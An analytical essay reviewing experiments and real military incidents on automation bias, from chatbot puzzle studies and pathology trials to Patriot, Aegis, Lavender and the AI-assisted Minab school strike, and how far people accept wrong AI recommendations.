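The older aids gave users a gauge reading or warned them of a drug interaction. A chatbot can answer almost any question and give reasons for its answer, which has led some psychologists to look for a deeper kind of reliance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define **cognitive surrender** as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from handing over a defined task while continuing to think, as people do with a calculator.

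The three main experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short justification.

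In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants who had access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some participants who "followed" it would have written the same answer anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake that people tend to make by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, and it is still substantial.

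It is harder to say whether these people surrendered. Shaw and Nave recorded whether participants opened the chat and what they answered, which doesn't distinguish someone who read the justification carefully and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without thinking. One hint is that people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

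Their third experiment comes closest to testing whether people learn from a system's failures. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they consulted. People evidently can scrutinise answers more when they have a reason to and can see the errors, but the experiment introduced money and feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects.

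Trust in AI predicted who would follow the chatbot in the first two experiments. Scores on a short intelligence test predicted this only in the first, so these results give little reason to think that intelligent analysts would avoid accepting wrong recommendations.

Perhaps people accept the same wrong advice more often in polished prose than as a bare label, because they take good writing as a sign of competence. Shaw and Nave did not vary the style, so their results can't test this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but finds no direct test in the studies it reviews. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. That study shows that the problem extends to language models, but not that the prose caused it. The radiologists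 in the mammogram study went wrong after seeing only a suggested category, so people can accept wrong advice even without fluent writing.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI, separately from malfunctions. This distinction fits the evidence here, because people may lose the ability to check a system even when it performs exactly as its tests predicted, errors included.

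### The cost of a check, and the dispute over time pressure

The time it takes to check a recommendation cannot fully explain why people accept wrong ones. People who consider that time should check less when checks take longer, but in some of these experiments people skipped checks that took very little time. The gauges in the flight task were on the same screen as the aid, and the drug reference was part of the prescribing software.

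Heavier workloads have had mixed effects. When Lyell and colleagues gave medical students eight medicines to prescribe instead of three, the share of time spent in the drug reference fell from about 34% to 20%, but just as many students looked up the medicine that mattered. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that neither complexity nor interruptions changed the effect of wrong alerts. Students who missed errors reported a lower mental load than those who caught them. This counts against the idea that they were overwhelmed, although the work may have felt lighter because they skipped the checks.

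Studies disagree most clearly about the effect of time limits. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants did this once unaided and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on screen. They had ten seconds each for half of the images in each round.

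Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided decisions (7%), a professional who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice led a professional to correct a wrong answer. The average estimate still moved closer to the truth with the AI, because the average also includes improvements that don't cross the threshold.

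The 7% falls within the 6–11% range that Rosbach and colleagues take from Goddard's review. The 7% is a share of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right, so it does not mean that the professionals resisted wrong advice 93% of the time. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled clinical estimate, from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

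The researchers also looked for **anchoring**, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Part of the AI's weight may not be due to anchoring, because a second look at the image could also have moved people towards the truth, and so towards the AI's estimate whenever it was accurate. Nobody made a second estimate without the AI, so the study could not separate the two effects.

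The professionals moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had only ten seconds. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The number of right answers that turned wrong was 19 both with and without the time limit. These wrong answers missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it, but chance could easily explain the difference because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

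Shaw and Nave found no such increase in reliance. In their second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle slightly reduced use of the chatbot, from 53.9% of puzzles to 49.9%. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). Among earlier studies, according to Rosbach and colleagues, Rice and colleagues (2008) found more dependence on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found less.

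One likely reason for the disagreement is that the advice took more effort to get in one experiment than in the other. The AI's estimate was already on the pathologists' screen, so using it took no time and ignoring it meant doing the work alone. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, type a question and read the reply while the clock ran. Under a time limit, people may cut back on either checking the advice or asking for it, depending on which takes longer. Neither experiment varied how long these steps took, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, an analyst is in the pathologists' position when the yellow box appears without her asking and last week's footage takes several minutes to find.

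## What have experiments on military and intelligence decisions found?

Experiments on military decisions have produced results that seem to conflict. West Point cadets took an algorithm's wrong advice in about 4% of trials. Civilians in a simulated drone war abandoned their own judgement in up to two-thirds of the cases where a robot disagreed with them, although the robot's answers were random. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from an intelligence officer. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and whether participants had anything to check the advice against.

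### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had 9,000 participants, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

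In each of those ten rounds, the participant first gave an answer. A "team member" then usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. When no advice came, the first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its identification was correct.

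Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, and combined the scores into one index of AI background. According to their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index switched after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% further up the index, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most come closest to trusting it the right amount.

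The rise is modest and may not be a rise in bias, because the researchers counted every switch after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who switches more often may be correcting more mistakes as well as making more. A chart in the appendix shows that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background used the advice correctly about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. That supports the idea that knowledge helps, but it isn't evidence for or against a peak in the middle.

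The decline at high scores is based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index, and the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. Using Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients, the curve reaches 16% only at a score of 1. At 0.86 it is about 19%, roughly where it started. The raw averages also decline at higher scores, so the curve may well be real, but it is not a reliable basis for predicting how an AI specialist would behave.

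Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. A person who can't tell the two kinds of aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

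Whether participants favored the AI or the human analyst depended on how the adviser was described. They switched most often for the human analyst when the description mentioned extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when it said the adviser was still in training.

### What the West Point numbers count

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

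| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds, advice right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Advice right, but no switch to it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated share of wrong advice followed, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong in only about half of the rounds. In their statistical model, which uses just those rounds, the rates are about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets (with a 95% range of 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

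Even these rates understate how often advice did damage, because the denominator includes rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and so could not switch from right to wrong. A commander would most like to know how often someone who has the right answer gives it up because the software disagrees.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often participants abandoned a right answer after wrong advice. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have included wrong advice. If cadets were right at first as often as they were in practice (77%), they started with the right answer in about 199 of those rounds and abandoned it in 20, or 10%. The public were right in 52% of practice rounds, so the same calculation gives 143 out of about 414, or 35%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because participants had no time limit in practice and saw the whole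 aircraft. Still, the cadets' advantage looks larger on this measure than in the headline figures.

The figures on algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%), and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But only about 258 of the cadets' rounds should have included correct advice, and the reported number of rejections is 229. Taken literally, these counts mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, not 44.4%.

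That is hard to believe of people who got 77% of the practice rounds right without help. The count probably includes every cadet who gave the right answer, saw the algorithm agree, and kept it. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it, so participants who agreed from the start could not be counted as following it. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer out of confidence rather than distrust of the system, but people who already agree with the advice aren't rejecting it at all. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how often cadets reject good advice. Measuring that would require knowing how many cadets started with a wrong answer, received the right one, and kept their own.

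### Why the cadets did better

The lower rate of following wrong advice is a sounder result, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI lowered the rate, but say they can't prove it.

Skill at the task could also explain the cadets' advantage. They were much better at identifying aircraft, so they could more often see that the advice was wrong. The advantage remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment does not fully account for the difference in skill.

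The two groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were in wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but the experiment measured how people respond to advice labelled "AI", and three years of using chatbots could easily have changed that.

The two groups differ in other ways too. The cadets were 72% male and the public sample 43%, though the model adjusts for this. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6% completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. Those who volunteered may have been more careful than those who didn't.

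Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain why the cadets made fewer errors. They scored well above the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but in the model neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being a West Point cadet was associated with fewer errors, which could reflect general military training, the selection of applicants, or taking the exercise more seriously.

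The cadets responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was said to have undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was said to be still in training. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Responding this way is a good habit when the descriptions are accurate, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the untested one, and the cadets had no means of checking the claim. Officers who respond to test results could be easier for a supplier to mislead by exaggerating them.

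Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The article's headline overstates the result, because the experiment did not compare cadets before and after any training.

### When people can't check

Unlike participants in the easier aircraft rounds, those in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) could not look at the decisive evidence again. The researchers first reminded them that mistakes could mean the deaths of children. Participants then watched eight grey images flash past for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image came back without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been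 marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its answer, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected onto a screen. In the second, 423 people took part online. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
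|---|---|---|
| Participants right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants also reversed their decision on whether to fire in 61.9% and 66.7% of the cases where the robot disagreed. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and they received no evidence that it was good at the task.

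Changing one's mind in this position can be reasonable. Suppose a participant expects to be right 70% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the participant is right is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance that only the robot is right is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the robot would be right in 63% of disagreements. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale. Their error was to assume that an unknown machine was competent, and they never saw a result that could have corrected that assumption.

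People who changed their answers had also been less confident in their first answer, averaging about 50%, compared with 66–67% for those who kept theirs. People who were right at first were less likely to change, which suggests that participants still took some account of the evidence, even though they gave up many correct answers.

The humanoid's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed and in 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. That matters because military software looks much more like the text box. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to the adviser being a machine. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

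People sometimes follow a mistaken AI recommendation even when the evidence against it is on screen. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which 113 people faced five imaginary nuclear crises with North Korea. In the last one, 25 warning indicators suggested little danger, but a supposed AI system put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first. Of the participants who had earlier seen the system perform well, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI advice and 9.1% of those who had earlier seen the system fail badly.

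These percentages are consistent with about 11 launches in the first group and three or four in each of the others, so a handful of people account for the difference. Most participants had no relevant expertise, only one scenario tested the effect, and no group received the same warning from a human. The thesis justifies running a better experiment but can't support any estimate of what officers on a nuclear warning shift would do.

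### When the tool gets ignored or gets in the way

Software can also have no effect on people's decisions. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. Their results, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, led them to question an assumption shared by optimists and pessimists about such tools, that soldiers will pay attention to them. If soldiers ignore the labels, they avoid being misled by wrong ones but also get no benefit from correct ones.

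A tool can do harm without giving a wrong recommendation. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports an experiment in which participants defended a simulated ship against aircraft, some of them with an extra tool for noticing changes on the display. Those with the tool classified aircraft about as accurately as those without it, but hostile aircraft hit their ship more often, so classification accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm. Participants with the tool also reported a heavier workload, probably because it was one more thing to watch.

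In another naval task, from *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had automated help finding the hostile ship among several. Those who saw the reasons behind the software's suggestions evidently spent time on them, but were no more accurate than those who did not. The explanations mostly described what a suspicious ship was doing, which participants could already work out once they knew which ship to look at.

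### Approving a strike

Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler studied strike decisions, which require more than identifying an object, in by far the largest military sample here, 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their article, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they built a close replica of a decision support system now used for military targeting and ran two experiments with it.

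According to Shereshevsky's summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human officers than on information from the system, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

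This experiment is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it is less conclusive about whether they judge well. The researchers call the lower approval rate for the computer's recommendations algorithm aversion, but it is harmful only if the refused strikes deserved approval. If the real system makes more mistakes than a good intelligence officer, it is sensible to be more reluctant to act on its recommendations.

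Comparing how often people approve recommendations from two sources also doesn't show whether they approve too many overall. Suppose participants in a hypothetical experiment approved 80% of the strikes proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by software, but only half of each group deserved approval. The participants would appear averse to the algorithm even though they approved far too many of the strikes it proposed.

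For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the extra detail helped. The abstract says that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations, but Shereshevsky reports only that approval of the system's recommendations caught up with approval of the officers'. The detail may have helped participants recognise sound recommendations, which would be an improvement, or it may have made all recommendations look sounder, which would be dangerous. An experiment could distinguish these effects by including recommendations that the detail showed to be wrong.

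The participants also knew that nobody would die. One reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered whether they were on their best behaviour, given reports that operators in Gaza approved a system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations" and argues for more research into the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

### Moral advice and stated trust

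Some military decisions have no right answer to score the advice against. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months doing command exercises with an adviser. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million).

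After making a first choice, the cadets received written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About two-thirds of all 62 cadets ended with their original choice, and most of the rest ended up more protective of civilians than at the start.

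The near-identical shares suggest that a robot can influence such judgements about as much as a person can. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers kept asking. And all the cadets heard the case for fewer deaths before the case for civilians, so the order of the advice, as well as its content, may have contributed to the final change in their answers.

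The cadets' comments did not match their choices well. Several cadets advised by the robot dismissed it as a moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet cadets in the robot group changed their minds as often as those with a human adviser. Many cadets gave the number of lives saved as their reason for changing, so they may have accepted the argument while distrusting its source.

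Surveys that ask officers how much they trust AI should be read with caution. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko reports an October 2023 survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, which presents invented systems with randomly varied features and measures which features change people's answers. Technical features, how commanders would use the system and how it would be overseen all affected the officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. His earlier summary of research on service members, *Trust but verify* (2024), likewise reported that trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

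These officers were more senior than the cadets and closer to real command, which makes their views valuable. But the survey recorded what they said they would trust and included no wrong advice for them to catch, so it can't show whether the officers who valued oversight most would also have noticed the most errors.

### Which people and tasks remain untested

None of these experiments measured how often working intelligence analysts accept wrong advice. The CETaS exercise with British officials came closest to analysts' work, but it examined what made officials comfortable with an output. An analyst who has studied one country's missile forces for ten years might reject a bad label at once, or might be so used to a dependable classifier that she no longer checks its labels. Results from cadets with an average age of 22 don't show which is more likely. Kahn and colleagues also say similar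 experiments are needed with non-commissioned officers, officers from other branches, and those in the middle or late stages of their careers.

Most of the tasks offered two answers, such as friend or enemy, shoot or hold fire, approve or refuse. Participants did not have to take apart a fused icon, question the order of a target list, or find the one unsupported sentence in an assessment drafted by a language model. Planning a route for collecting intelligence also differs from these two-answer tasks, because one plan may cover more sites while another takes less time. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) used a civilian substitute, asking participants to check plans for long-distance delivery lorries. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024) addresses the same problem in intelligence gathering itself. In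 such tasks, researchers need to measure how much worse a plan became, because counting right and wrong answers would leave out most of the important information.

These experiments include almost no tests of omission errors, in which people miss something because the software failed to mark it. In the aircraft task, participants always answered before any advice arrived, and when none arrived they had no second chance to answer. The experiment therefore could not show whether they would have overlooked an unmarked aircraft, the same kind of error as missing the launcher under the trees.

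The mix of right and wrong advice was also unusual. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the adviser did no better than chance, and a military would be unlikely to field a classifier that was wrong half the time. Analysts would more often face a system that is right for weeks and then fails. Testing how they respond to such a failure takes far more than ten or twelve rounds. Tossell's cadets worked with their adviser for three months, but the researchers tested its influence on only one dilemma.

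Participants in these experiments generally made each decision alone. None had to tell a superior officer that a target two other people had already approved was misidentified. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams, because standing orders could require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and the resulting errors would then come from the organisation rather than from individual bias.

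## What happened when recommendations were wrong in real operations?

Researchers running an experiment plant the error and know what the participant could see, but investigators of a real strike have to work out what the error was and what the analyst could see, often from secret records and anonymous sources. They also have to separate automation bias from other failures that lead to the same result. For example, if an analyst wrongly confirms that a drilling rig is a launcher, any of four things may have gone wrong.

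| Cause | What happened with the drilling rig | Would a more sceptical analyst at the same screen have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The footage showed a drill, but she relied on the label | Yes |
| Bad data | The target database had listed the farm as a launch site for years | Only by looking outside the database |
| A missing link | A colleague had identified the rig, but in a program that her system couldn't read | Only if she found the colleague |
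| Staffing | Nobody had the time, or the job, of opening the footage | There was no such analyst |

Several of these problems can contribute to the same strike, but it helps to separate them because they need different fixes. Training analysts to be sceptical, for example, will not fix a failure caused by two unconnected databases.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot is an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors towards them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

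Operators had some means of questioning such a label, according to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They could judge a radar track for themselves from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an automatic "friend or foe" query. They could also run the battery in semi-automatic mode, in which the system identifies threats but a person must order the attack. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in that mode and a person approved an attack on a misidentified track.

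The Army had encouraged its Patriot crews to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made fully automatic engagement the default, and its training relied on rote drills. The Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kahn and colleagues, operators had become biased towards reacting quickly and trusting the system.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation, however. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found several human and technical failures and criticised the Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The system's labels were already wrong when operators saw them. Army guidance warned crews that they would have very little time to decide once the system had classified something as a ballistic missile, so a wrong label could also take away the time they needed to question it.

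Fifteen years earlier, in July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, an air defence system that works much like the Patriot. Later analysis found that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacker might, and the ship fired.

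This was under-reliance, since the output was right and the crew acted against it. But the crew may not have distrusted Aegis. Kahn and colleagues say the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which suggests they misread the display rather than considered its output and rejected it. They also had reason to expect an attack, which can lead a crew to misread a correct display. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, there had been intelligence warnings of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

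Kahn and colleagues argue from the two cases that organisations can build opposite biases into very similar technology. The Army tended to leave decisions to the Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors work together to identify a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual also warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might not be working.

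The comparison is plausible, but a few incidents can't show how much these policies mattered. The Vincennes was fighting a sea battle, and the two sets of events were fifteen years apart. The Navy manual dates from 1991, so it doesn't show what the crew had learned by 1988. The manual also shows that scepticism about a machine is different from caution about firing, because sailors who were short of time and couldn't get the correct response to the query were to assume that the aircraft was an enemy.

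### Lavender

Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza, proposed people as targets. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) relays the main claims of the best-known account of it, from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. According to that account, Israeli personnel early in the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that as many as 10% of those choices were errors. Sources told +972 that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man.

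If that is accurate, the officers had the authority to stop a strike but did little checking. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman whom the system had listed as a fighter, but not a man who shared a fighter's name or had inherited his phone. To find that error, an officer would need access to the calls, contacts or movements that put the name on the list, and time to read them.

If the 10% figure is the share of listed people who did not belong on the list, it leaves out any Hamas members whom Lavender missed. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as membership, since a looser definition would lower the error rate even if the list stayed the same.

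The Israeli military rejected the account when +972 published it in April 2024, and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Part of this disagreement is about terminology, since a database that cross-references sources can still produce a ranked list of names, whether or not its owner calls it AI. The disagreement about what officers did is harder to resolve, because a rule requiring independent examination does not show that officers followed it. Logs of how long each approval took and how many names officers rejected would be much better evidence than anonymous testimony or an official denial.

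Even on +972's account, some officers may have been following policy when they approved Lavender's recommendations, rather than overestimating its accuracy out of automation bias. They may have known that one name in ten was wrong and approved quickly because commanders had accepted that rate. Teaching those officers about the system's errors would change little.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security describes a third strike and identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have operated in the war.

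President Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack, The Intercept (2026) reported, but a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that American forces were probably responsible. According to Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, the United States had by June acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

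Sources differ on how many people died in the Minab school strike. Airwars identified at least 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and the UN mission gives the same two figures. In April the Minab prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, replacing an earlier official figure of 168. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 teachers died, though other sources give 168 as the total for all victims.

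#### An old entry and an unread note

The error began in the target records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the analyst's note never reached commanders.

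An analyst had done a useful check of the individual case, but the people choosing targets couldn't see the note recording the result. The note was also weaker than a formal objection because nobody had to answer it.

Outdated images made things worse. The imagery was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. The New Arab describes satellite pictures from 2013 that show the school and the base as part of one compound, and pictures from three years later that show a new fence. If both reports are right, the old imagery was recent enough to show the fence, but someone still had to notice it and ask what was on the other side.

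These problems are older than AI targeting. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data US forces used in Syria were 10 or 20 years old. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept that relying on outdated imagery was common. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

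#### Who could have stopped the strike

Commanders had the authority to remove the school from the list, but the record they had apparently described a military site. Target vetting could have checked that record. US doctrine makes this review optional, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had long been in decline as a career.

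Specialists in civilian harm might also have caught the error. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Bryant told ProPublica that Central Command had cut its ten-person team to one and restored only a handful of positions during the war. Bryant worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon until 2025, so he knows the subject but is not neutral about the cuts. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg found that such specialists did not assess the school before the strike and linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

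A larger team would have needed to start early. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets over an eight-hour shift would have had less than five minutes for each. Over several months, they could have compared the database with recent maps and marked the schools.

The United States may also have ignored intelligence warnings before the strike, according to reporting relayed by The New Arab. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. If people with authority over the targets received a warning, the failure was partly managerial, and linking the databases would not have been enough to prevent it.

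#### What Maven contributed

Maven's role is the most disputed part of the case. According to EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

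Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources with a different view and says the early speculation that AI caused the strike was wrong. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People could have left the wrong entry in the database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and a person could then have approved the strike. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

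It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The database already listed the site as a military facility, so planners working by hand might have chosen it too. But they would probably have prepared fewer targets and spent longer on each, with more chances to notice the school. Keating cites Bloomberg's finding that the school was one of 1,000 targets US forces struck that day in a barrage made possible by Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that Claude suggested the school.

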